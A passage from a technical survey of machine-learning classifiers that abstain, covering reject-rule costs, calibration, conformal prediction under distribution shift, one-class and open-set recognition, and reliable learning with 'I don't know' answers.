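The monitor should send a case to the technician when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.99. Above that range, stopping has a lower expected loss than inspecting, and below it, carrying on does.

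Without a technician, the monitor should stop the line whenever $100(1-p) < 5p$, that is, when the probability $p$ exceeds 0.952. With a technician, the cases between 0.952 and 0.99 are inspected instead of stopping the line, as is a much wider band of cases in which the line would have kept running. Raising the stopping threshold to 0.99 without adding the technician makes things worse, because at a probability of 0.98 the line would keep running at an expected cost of 4.9, when stopping it would have an expected cost of 2.

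Rejecting is worthwhile for some cases only if the lower threshold is below the upper one. With a false positive costing $c_{FP}$ and a false negative costing $c_{FN}$, this means

$$\frac{d}{c_{FN}} < 1 - \frac{d}{c_{FP}}, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{c_{FP}\,c_{FN}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

On the production line the limit is $500/105$, or about 4.76. This is the expected cost of the most doubtful case, at a probability of 0.952, where stopping and carrying on have the same expected cost. If an inspection costs more than this, even the most doubtful case is not worth inspecting. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same condition and credits it to earlier work by Pietraszek. Scoring rules that penalize a language model more for a wrong answer than for "I don't know" use similar arithmetic.

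Anyone auditing the system would have to ask for the costs, because they can't tell from the thresholds alone how bad the designers considered each mistake. Hu showed that the costs contain redundant parameters once rejection is possible, so different sets of costs can produce the same decisions. For instance, the thresholds 0.2 and 0.99 also follow if a false positive costs 51.5, a false negative 8.5, and a rejection 2 when there is no fault and 0.5 when there is one. A false positive is then about six times as bad as a false negative, instead of 20 times.

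Costs and benefits can determine whether rejecting a case is ever worthwhile. In a small medical experiment, reported in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, Tortorella (2000) trained a neural network to diagnose diabetes from the records of 768 women and tried seven sets of costs and benefits. He defined the price of a rejection as the price of having another system classify the case. In four of the seven sets, rejecting was never worthwhile, because correct diagnoses were valuable enough that a guess would at least break even on average, even for the most doubtful patient.

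In the other three sets, errors were penalized more heavily and rejecting improved the overall result. With the heaviest penalties, the best thresholds rejected 70% of the women with diabetes in the test set and 57% of those without it, so the program mainly sent people for another test. The test set was only part of a fifth of the records, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Pricing the fallback

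The price of a rejection should include the fallback's mistakes. Suppose that in the character example a clerk's time costs 0.04 per character, and the engineers set $d = 0.04$. The machine then rejects the first three groups, 300 characters in all. But the clerk misreads 8% of them, which adds 0.08 to the price of a rejection and brings it to 0.12.

| | Priced at 0.04 | Priced at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
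| Characters sent to the clerk | 300 | 100 |
| Errors by the machine | 7 | 17 |
| Errors by the clerk | 24 | 8 |
| All errors | 31 | 25 |
| Total cost, including the clerk's time | 43 | 29 |
| Machine's selective risk | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The lower price leads to more errors and a higher cost, because the clerk is less accurate than the machine on the 200 characters in the third group. But it also almost halves the machine's selective risk, so a report on the machine alone would show an improvement.

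The clerk's error rate may also differ between groups. A character too smudged for the machine could be too smudged for a person, and if the clerk also misreads half of the worst 40, sending them over adds the cost of the clerk's time without reducing errors. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this with a version of Chow's rule in which the price is a function $c(x)$ of the input. Estimating $c(x)$ is the hard part, because someone has to check the fallback's answers on the cases it actually receives.

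Without a fallback, rejecting a case means taking no action. If the production line has no technician, the line keeps running after a rejection, and at a probability of 0.9 the loss is 4.5 instead of 1.

Engineers who can't price a rejection can limit the number of rejections instead. Chow's 1957 paper included this option, which minimizes errors at a given rejection rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* mentions a method that limits the rejection rate separately for positive and negative cases. Such a limit suits a fallback with a fixed capacity, such as a clinic with 20 appointments a day, but it doesn't show whether those appointments are worth their cost.

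The person who chooses $d$ may not be the one who bears the consequences of a rejection, and a single threshold can turn away some groups more often than others. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that an operator could even manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping the model highly accurate. He proposed detecting this by auditing the model's confidence and having the operator prove that the answers come from the audited model.

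### From known probabilities to trained models

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Extreme thresholds are also hard to check. To confirm to within half a percentage point that a model is wrong 1% of the time near a threshold of 0.99, engineers need about 1,500 labelled cases with scores in that range.

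Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) asked what a learner could guarantee without knowing the probabilities. They described its performance by a curve of risk against coverage, and studied the case in which the labels contain no mistakes and one of the candidate rules is correct. The learner can then keep every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answer only when all of them agree. Since the correct rule is among them, every answer is correct, even on an unfamiliar input. But coverage falls towards zero when the family of rules is large enough, which was also the weakness of Taylor and colleagues' "unambiguously positive" cases.

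Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied selective classification to deep neural networks and dropped the requirement of perfect answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and a program uses labelled examples held back from training to look for a confidence threshold that achieves it. The program has to allow for the possibility that a low error count occurred by chance. For example, if the true error rate were 2%, a set of 5,000 accepted examples would contain 70 or fewer errors only about one time in a thousand. A count that low is good evidence that the rate is below 2%, although the program needs slightly stronger evidence because it tries several thresholds.

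On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses. Image classifiers have improved much since then, but this kind of guarantee is still useful. The guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the held-back ones.

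Chow's rule and Geifman and El-Yaniv's method both reject inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri (2016) argued that a separate function should determine what to reject. Suppose a machine fails when it overheats and also when its grease freezes, but the classifier can learn only a single cut-off temperature. If it learns to predict a fault above 100 degrees, it will wrongly predict no fault at −40, with high confidence because −40 is far from the cut-off. A separate rejection function can learn to decline everything below −20, even though the classifier can't learn that cold also causes faults.

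Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri trained the classifier and the rejection function together, with a penalty of 1 for each error on an accepted case and a fixed penalty for each rejection. They reported clear improvements over the best confidence-based method of the time. As with SelectiveNet, the classifier may become less accurate on the rejected cases.

Some tasks, such as captioning photographs, have too many good answers to list as classes and assign probabilities to. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to measure how well each caption matched its image, and rejected captions that matched poorly. The raw match scores were unreliable, so they compared each caption with the captions of similar images and with deliberately wrong alternatives. This improved the choice of which captions to reject without retraining the captioning model.

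### Real curves and the ideal curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real selective classifiers with one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ when it answers everything, then at coverage $c$ this ideal version has an accuracy of

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

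At best, a classifier that is right on 800 of 1,000 cases would decline the other 200 and make no errors. If it answered 900, 100 of those answers would be wrong and its accuracy would be 88.9%. Real classifiers do worse because some of their mistakes have high confidence scores and some of their correct answers have low ones.

Rabanser and Papernot showed that the gap between the two curves is at most the sum of five terms. No method can remove the first, which comes from truly ambiguous inputs. The others cover a model too simple to learn the best rule, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, chance in a finite test set, and imperfect training and distribution shift. The terms can affect one another (a stronger model usually also ranks its answers better), so the sum doesn't cleanly separate how much each cause contributes. The analysis also treats all errors as equally bad,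 so it would need extending before it could apply to the production line.

One of their findings concerns calibration. A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers often improve calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores. But if the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, their order is unchanged, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same cases and makes the same errors.

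To test this, they trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, the most common rescaling method, consistently improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder answers when there are more than two classes, but only slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most because it changed the order of the answers, but it takes about five times as much computation as using one network.

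Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with the fixed number $1-d$. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. With $d = 0.1$, the rule accepts those answers, although their expected loss is 0.15 and the loss from rejecting them would be 0.1. Rescaling the reported confidence to 85% makes the rule reject them. Calibration determines whether Chow's threshold selects the right combination of risk and coverage from those that the order of the scores makes possible.

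Developers can check whether the order could be better by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first one's confidence does, the order can be improved. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, only the averaged networks and those trained with a method that relabels uncertain examples could reliably predict their own errors.

### A threshold set on familiar data

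Developers choose a threshold using cases they already have, and nothing guarantees that it will suit different ones. The gap grew as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images more severely, and also when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. Abstention no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. The satellite imagery models in *Beyond Accuracy* failed in the same way. Algorithms that guarantee low error under arbitrary shift also use unlabelled examples of the new inputs.

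*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) measured the problem on engineering data, where the task was to predict quantities instead of classes. It tested 12 methods on seven public datasets. Each method predicts a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The hit rate here is the share of ranges that do contain it. Statisticians also call this "coverage", which is different from the share of cases answered.

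The researchers tested every method at three levels of shift. At the first level, the test cases were a random sample from the same source as the training cases. At the second, they overlapped with the training cases but came more often from one end of the scale, such as hotter days. At the third, they were of a kind missing from the training data. For example, the researchers trained the methods to predict the strength of concrete up to 28 days old, then tested them on older concrete. They repeated every test five times and adjusted each method's settings using only the original data, as an engineer would have to before putting a system into use.

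Eleven of the methods always give a range. Their average hit rates were between 81% and 96% on familiar cases, between 81% and 94% under the mild shift, and between 40% and 75% under the hard one. Under the mild shift, most methods had a hit rate in their worst subgroup that was 5 to 10 percentage points below their average. Under the hard shift, the researchers detected no consistent difference in the methods' rankings, although seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

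The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can abstain. It uses the model's errors on labelled cases held back from training, and gives more weight to cases that resemble the new one. The new case also gets a weight, because its error is unknown. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, the method can't give a finite range with 95% certainty, so it gives no answer. For example, with 100 held-back cases of weight 1, it answers a new case of weight 1 (about 1% of the total) but declines one of weight 10 (about 9%).

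| Prediction task and hard shift | Abstention, familiar cases | Abstention, mild shift | Abstention, hard shift | Hit rate when it answered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, older concrete | 1% | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating needs, more window area | 0% | 54% | 100% | no answers |
| Power plant output, hotter weather | 0% | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance, higher speeds | 31% | 76% | 100% | no answers |
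| Ship turbine wear, higher speeds | 0% | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| Jet engine life, new type of fault | 0% | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air pollution sensor, winter | 0% | 0% | 68% | 95% |

On average, the method abstained on about 5% of familiar cases, 22% under the mild shift and 85% under the hard shift. Its accuracy on the cases it answered usually stayed close to 95%. The concrete result is an exception, but it rests on only about eight answers per repetition.

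Some of the abstention comes from a shortage of data rather than a shift. With fewer than 19 equally weighted held-back cases, a new case always has more than 5% of the total weight. The yacht dataset was close to this limit, which explains why the method declined 31% of cases there without any shift. Better weights would not have helped. Under the mild shift, abstention rose from 26% to 28% when the researchers used the exact weights on the six datasets that allowed the comparison.

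An ordinary confidence threshold can't be expected to respond this way. Weighted conformal prediction compared the new inputs, without their true values, with the old ones before giving a result. A model that receives only one case at a time may remain confident. In the heating example, methods based on decision trees were trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25%. At 40%, two of them still predicted as if the glazing were 25%, giving an average heating load of 22.8 when the true average was 25.4. Their ranges stayed as narrow as before and contained the true value at most 4% of the time. A rule that accepted only predictions with narrow ranges would have accepted these.

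An average of five neural networks failed differently. Its ranges were generally wider where its errors were larger, so their width still helped separate better predictions from worse ones. But the ranges were too narrow overall, with a hit rate of 60%, so a threshold chosen on familiar data would have accepted too many predictions. Lawal and colleagues suggest that widening the ranges could correct this, but they didn't test whether engineers could work out the right amount from the original data.

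Held-back data can also be too similar to the training data. The jet engine dataset has many records from each engine. When the researchers held back random records instead of whole engines, the methods had already learned from other records of the same engines, so their errors on the held-back records were unusually small. This made the ranges 10% to 30% narrower, and the hit rate on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points even without a shift. A hospital could make the same mistake by holding back individual scans instead of all the scans from some patients.

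A shift can also leave the inputs looking normal. In winter, at most 1.6% of the pollution sensor's readings on any one measurement were outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the readings related to the actual pollution. Weighted conformal prediction answered 32% of these cases with a hit rate of 95%. However, its guarantee doesn't cover this kind of change, because comparing inputs can't reveal it. Detecting it requires new measurements of the actual pollution.

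If a model does abstain more often after a shift, the fallback has to handle the extra cases. A plant that planned for technicians to check 5% of predictions would need them to check 85%, 17 times as many. If the technicians can't keep up, the delays raise the penalty for each rejection above the $d$ that the engineers used to set the threshold.

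## Drawing a tight boundary around known examples: one-class and open-set classifiers

The heating predictions showed that a model can stay confident about buildings unlike any in its training data. One-class classifiers, which don't rely on that kind of confidence, learn a boundary around examples of a single class, such as records of a machine running normally, and treat everything outside it as unknown. The best-known ones are designed to leave some training examples outside the boundary, because including them would make the accepted region much larger.

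### The smallest sphere, with exceptions

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, put the smallest possible sphere around the examples and charge a price for each one outside it:

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i-a\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Each of the $n$ examples is a list of numbers $x_i$, and the sphere has centre $a$ and radius $R$. The slack $\xi_i$ is zero for an example inside the sphere, and for an example outside, it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$. The constant $C$ is the penalty for each unit of slack.

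*Sampling Method for Fast Training of Support Vector Data Description* (2016) sets $C = 1/(nf)$, where $f$ is the share of outliers the engineers expect. With 1,000 examples and $f = 0.05$, $C$ is 0.02. If 60 examples are outside the sphere, increasing $R^2$ by a small $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the first term of the objective and subtracts $60 \times 0.02\,\delta = 1.2\,\delta$ from the second, so the sphere should grow. With 40 outside, the same increase subtracts only $0.8\,\delta$, so the sphere should shrink. The best sphere therefore leaves out at most 50 examples.

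The penalty for leaving an example outside the sphere depends on how far outside it is, so one extreme example can badly distort the boundary. Suppose 999 sensor readings lie between −1 and 1, and the thousandth is a faulty reading of 1,000. With one measurement, the sphere is just an interval. An interval from −1 to 1 would leave out only the faulty reading, but the penalty uses squared distance and is so large that the centre moves towards the fault. The resulting interval runs from about −0.9 to 39.

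A Gaussian kernel prevents this by replacing ordinary distance with a similarity that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 for distant ones. A reading of 1,000 then counts as no further away than any other reading that resembles none of the examples. The kernel also lets the boundary bend to follow the data. *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* (2017) points out that a plain sphere can enclose a lot of space with few training examples in it, for instance when the data form a curve.

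Engineers have to choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A very small bandwidth produces a separate region around each example, much like the bare list of numbers in Yudkowsky's example. A very large one produces a boundary close to the plain sphere.

### Fifty exceptions in a thousand

The one-class support vector machine, from Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a plane instead of a sphere:

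$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ is the position of an example in the space that the kernel defines. The vector $w$ sets the plane's orientation, and $w\cdot\Phi(x_i)$ is the example's score. The system accepts an input if its score reaches the threshold $\rho$, and $\xi_i$ is how far a training example falls short of it. The plane's distance from the origin is $\rho/\|w\|$, so the objective pushes the plane away from the origin and close to the examples.

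The parameter $\nu$ (nu) limits the fraction of training examples that can fall outside the boundary. The documentation for scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* describes it as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors, the examples on or outside the boundary that determine its position.

With $\nu = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples, each unit of shortfall carries a penalty of $1/(0.05 \times 1{,}000) = 0.02$. Raising $\rho$ by one unit improves the objective by 1 but adds a penalty of 0.02 for every excluded example, so it stops helping once 50 are excluded. At most 50 examples end up outside, and at least 50 are outside or on the boundary. A typical result might be 47 outside and six on the boundary. With a Gaussian kernel and $f = \nu$, the plane and the sphere give the same accepted region.

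The method would exclude about 50 of the 1,000 records even if all of them came from a healthy machine. The documentation gives 0.5 as the default for $\nu$, so an engineer who never changes it could exclude up to half of the examples.

$\nu$ also does not limit how many new cases the system rejects. With a tiny bandwidth, the accepted regions can contain 95% of the training examples and almost none of the next day's normal readings, so engineers have to measure the rejection rate on examples held back from training.

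### The smallest region that holds 95%

Statisticians state the aim without spheres or planes. A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that contains at least a given share of the probability. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, write it as

$$\min_S\; \operatorname{vol}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(y \in S) \ge \delta$$

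where $y$ is a new case and $\delta$ might be 0.95. They also describe an older version, which Hartigan proposed in 1987. It looks for the region that maximizes $P_n(S) - \lambda \operatorname{vol}(S)$, where $P_n(S)$ is the share of training examples inside. Since $1 - P_n(S)$ is the training error, this is the same as minimizing training error plus $\lambda$ times volume. Turner's volume penalty makes the same trade for a classifier with several labels, and the dial calculation was an instance of Hartigan's.

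Someone still has to decide how to measure volume. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) assumes that the measure is known and that only the distribution of the data is unknown. This choice mattered in the dial example, where switching to a logarithmic scale changed which records were worth excluding.

Allowing exceptions also makes the computation much harder. A computer can efficiently find the smallest ball around all the points, but finding the smallest ball around a given share of them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Support vector data description avoids this problem by penalizing points by how far they fall outside the sphere instead of counting them, so its sphere isn't necessarily the smallest one that holds 95% of the examples.

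### From half-space to slab

One-class methods don't need information about how the known examples differ. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, note that putting several known classes inside one boundary loses the information that distinguishes them, and that drawing a separate boundary around each class detects novelty poorly. An open-set classifier must both sort examples into the known classes and label everything else as unknown. Chow's rule, by contrast, has no test for cases that belong to none of the known classes.

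Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They began with open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The function $f(x)$ is 1 if the system accepts an input and 0 if it doesn't. $O$ is open space, the region far from the known examples, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. A system that accepts 100 units of volume, 90 of them far from any example, has an open space risk of 0.9. The learner then looks for

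$$\arg\min_f\; \{R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)\}$$

where $R_E$ is the training error. The weight is on the errors here, so a larger $\lambda_r$ gives a wider accepted region.

An ordinary linear support vector machine does badly by this measure. It separates two classes with a plane and accepts everything on one side, a region called a half-space. If it learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs, it may well classify a raccoon as a dog, because the dog side extends without limit.

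The 1-vs-Set machine adds a second plane. It trains an ordinary linear machine, places another plane parallel to the first at the far edge of the positive examples, and accepts only inputs between the two. This region is a slab. The algorithm then moves each plane in or out, one example at a time, to minimize training error plus a measure of risk:

$$t + \frac{1}{t} + m$$

Here $t$ is the slab's thickness divided by the thickness needed to hold all the positive examples, and $m$ lets the user give extra weight to the space just around each plane. Without $m$, the risk is lowest at $t = 1$, where the slab exactly fits the positive examples and the risk is 2. At half or twice that thickness, the risk is 2.5. So this version leaves out positive examples only when doing so also removes enough negative ones, whereas Hartigan's objective leaves them out just to save space.

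A slab still extends without limit in every direction parallel to its planes. Scheirer and colleagues described each image by 3,780 numbers, and the slab limits only one combination of them, so an image can change in 3,779 other independent directions without crossing either plane.

They put the slab's open space risk at zero because a slab of fixed thickness fills a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. But their definition measures open space as a share of the accepted region, not of the ball. Suppose a strip 1 unit wide crosses a circle of radius 1,000, and all the known examples lie in a stretch of the strip 10 units long. The strip covers only 0.06% of the circle, compared with 50% for a half-plane, but 99.5% of the strip is outside that stretch. The second plane therefore removes most of the accepted space, but what remains is still almost entirely open.

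The slab helped in their experiments. They trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and drew the negative test images from another. When training included only three kinds of negative object, the 1-vs-Set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than an ordinary linear machine and 10,377 fewer than one with a Gaussian kernel. The comparison may overstate the slab's advantage, because the ordinary machines used the software's default settings. The one-class machines used $\nu = 0.5$.

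The slab and the ordinary machine performed about equally on face recognition with 12 known people and no strangers. A large gap opened in the slab's favor as the researchers added up to 82 strangers, so a test on known people alone would have missed the benefit.

Scheirer and colleagues suggested Gaussian kernels as the next step because these can enclose a finite region. Far from every example, all the similarities fall to zero and the score becomes a constant. In a one-class machine, that constant is below the threshold, so the machine rejects distant inputs. In a two-class machine, it can be on either side of the threshold, and if it is on the positive side, the accepted region is again infinite.

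### Better classifiers, better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether these specialized methods were necessary. They trained an ordinary neural network classifier for longer and with better methods, then used its highest raw output as a score for whether an image belonged to a known class. The table gives the chance that an image from a known class scores higher than one from an unknown class, so guessing would give 50%.

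| Benchmark | Known / unknown classes | Ordinary classifier, earlier result | Ordinary classifier, improved | Best specialized method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 / 4 | 97.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 6 / 4 | 88.6% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 / 4 | 67.7% | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR, 10 new classes | 4 / 10 | 81.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR, 50 new classes | 4 / 50 | 80.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
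| TinyImageNet photographs | 20 / 180 | 57.7% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

The improved classifier beat the specialized methods on four of the six benchmarks. Most of the gain came from changes to training, which alone raised the TinyImageNet figure to 82.7%. When Vaze and colleagues gave one of the leading specialized methods the same improvements, its average was almost identical to the ordinary classifier's.

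Accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95 across the standard benchmarks. This overstates how much a better classifier would improve detection, because the benchmarks vary in difficulty and harder datasets lower both scores. ImageNet gives better evidence because every model was tested on the same images. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within a single family of networks, the ResNets, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

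Vaze and colleagues explained the link through calibration. More accurate models should be better calibrated, and if unfamiliar images get low confidence, a better-calibrated model should be better at spotting them. But calibration describes how a model treats the known classes. The explanation also assumes that unknown classes will get low confidence, which did not hold for the heating models.

Later studies partly support the link between accuracy and the ability to detect new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared 54 models and found a nearly linear relationship at low and medium ImageNet accuracy. From about 75% upward, models with similar accuracy varied much more in how well they detected new classes, and their early training data mattered more. Weak classifiers also fit the pattern in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards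 Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), where models sorted brain recordings into three seizure types with only 55% to 74% accuracy. At a threshold that kept 95% of that accuracy, they accepted about 85% of the unknown seizures as known types.

The clearest rebuttal is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then got worse once advanced training methods pushed accuracy above the baseline. This is consistent with the near-perfect correlation among ResNets, because those models differ in size, while these 56 are the same size and differ in training. But it means a developer can't use accuracy alone to choose between two ways of training the same network.

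### Moving along the curve or shifting it

These results are compatible if accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones both depend on the features, the numbers a network computes from an input before assigning a label. Better features separate known classes from one another and from unknown ones. Once the features are fixed, tightening the boundary still makes the classifier reject more known cases.

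*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) shows both effects. The task is to recognize individual cows from muzzle photographs, using features from one of two networks. Both networks were over 99.5% accurate when every cow was known.

| Share of unknown cows accepted as known | Known cows identified, first network | Known cows identified, second network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
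| 1% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.1% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

The second network is better in every row, so changing the features helped both to identify known cows and to reject strangers. Within each column, fewer false acceptances mean fewer correct identifications. Suppose the first network sees 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown cows. Lowering the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% keeps out 90 more strangers, but the network correctly identifies 19 fewer known cows. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% keeps out only nine more strangers and loses another 28 known cows, so the number of known cows lost per additional stranger kept out rises from about 0.2 to about three. The researchers chose these thresholds using the test data, whereas a farm would have to set its own without knowing which cows were strangers.

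The tradeoff in this comparison is a loss of coverage rather than training accuracy. Vaze and colleagues' main measure can't show that loss because it averages over all thresholds. Their results are a good reason to improve the features before building a special boundary, but a hospital or factory that has already chosen its network still has to decide how many known cases to reject.

Changing the features doesn't always help both aims, either. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a system trained to recognize unfamiliar attacks on computer networks. It was much better than its rivals at telling unknown classes from known ones, but somewhat less accurate on the known classes, where its recall (the share of positive cases it found) was 92.9%, compared with 94.0% for the best rival. That loss is small if a new kind of attack does far more damage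 than a familiar one, though these measures don't account for damage.

### Distance and volume with thousands of measurements

A tight boundary requires a useful measure of closeness, which is harder to find as the number of measurements grows. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, two random points are about 12.9 apart on average, and 95% of such pairs are between 12.4 and 13.4 apart. Since almost every point is about equally far from every other, "near the examples" means very little. The problem is less extreme for real images because their pixels are related, which is one reason engineers measure distance between learned features instead of raw pixels.

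Volume is even more sensitive. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball whose radius is 1% too large has about 21,000 times the correct volume. Gao and colleagues present an efficient algorithm for finding a small region that holds a required share of the data. Its guarantee allows the equivalent of a radius too large by a factor of about $1 + d^{-1/3}$ in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants. For $d = 1{,}000$, the radius can be 10% too large, which multiplies the volume by about $10^{41}$. The guarantee is still much tighter than earlier ones for the same problem. Methods that first estimate the density of the data generally need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

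Measuring the volume inside a classifier's boundary by sampling is also difficult in high dimensions. The review *One-Class Classification* (2013) describes how Tax and Duin scattered artificial outliers and counted how many the classifier accepted. They used a sphere instead of a box because most of a high-dimensional box's volume is near its corners. In 30 dimensions, only about one in 50 trillion random points from a box would land in the largest ball that fits inside it. Even with the sphere, their experiments suggested that the method was feasible only up to about 30 dimensions, and modern networks often use hundreds or thousands of features.

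### When the features leave out what matters

Learned features share the weakness that Taylor and colleagues saw in autoencoders, because two different objects can have the same features. Suppose a pharmacy trains a network to tell apart several pills that all differ in shape. The network can do this perfectly while ignoring colour. If a dangerous pill then arrives with a familiar shape and a new colour, its features may be identical to those of a safe pill. Any boundary that accepts the safe pill will then accept the dangerous one too, whatever the value of $\nu$ or $\lambda_r$.

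Accuracy on known classes doesn't reveal this fault, because colour never affects the score. Krumpl and colleagues' results don't establish why detection got worse in their most accurate models, but the same fault may be part of the cause if the advanced training discarded details that weren't needed to distinguish the known classes.

Unknown classes that share most of their features with known ones are the hardest to detect. Vaze and colleagues tested this on bird photographs labelled with details such as foot colour and bill shape. Their improved classifier scored 88.3% on unknown species that shared few details with the known ones, and 79.3% on those that shared more. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes more similar to the known ones lowered the score by five or six points, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. A safety test with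 thousands of obviously strange inputs could therefore miss a classifier's errors on inputs that look almost normal.

Engineers can look for such gaps by changing one property at a time, such as by recolouring a photograph of a pill and checking whether the network's features for it change. They can also start from a network trained on a wider range of images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, early training on diverse data that included images similar to the unknown classes greatly improved detection with almost no change in accuracy. Vaze and colleagues had found a related exception to their trend in a network called ViT, whose training before the final stage had included some of the "unknown" categories. Engineers can infer little from these results about how such networks would handle a kind of object that is also missing from the wider collection.

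## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs with a guarantee: the Rejectron algorithm

The detectors in the last section work only if unfamiliar inputs have unusual features, which nobody can promise. Other researchers have asked what a learner can guarantee when the inputs it receives in use may come from anywhere. If it has to answer every input, it can guarantee almost nothing because, as with the cow photographs, its training examples don't determine the right answers for unfamiliar inputs. It can also be made to fail on inputs close to its training examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it. A filter that misses one explicit image in 10,000 is wrong every time if a spammer sends only that image.

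A program that may abstain can avoid these mistakes, but a worthwhile guarantee also has to limit how often it abstains.

### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for positive cases, "no" only for negative ones, and otherwise "I don't know". They also wanted the program to be useful, meaning it rarely outputs "I don't know" for cases from the same source as its training examples. One of their examples was the US tax rule on who counts as a dependant. A program that learned this rule from examples could output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died.

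Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's later method, theirs answers only when all the candidate rules that fit the examples agree. To keep the list of candidates short, a teacher has to break a complicated concept into simple parts and teach them one at a time. Without such help, a learner can need a very large number of examples to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof that learning even rectangles this way takes an exponential number of examples when there is no distribution shift.

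Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption that cases come from a fixed source. In their framework, an adversary presents cases one at a time, and the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and then see the right answer. With high probability, it must never answer wrongly, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times in total.

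For example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible instigator-peacemaker pairs. The learner predicts an outcome only when all the remaining pairs imply it. When they imply different outcomes, it outputs "I don't know", and that night's outcome rules out at least one pair. It can therefore output "I don't know" at most 89 times, whereas a learner that memorized the outcome for each group of customers might have to see all 1,024 groups.

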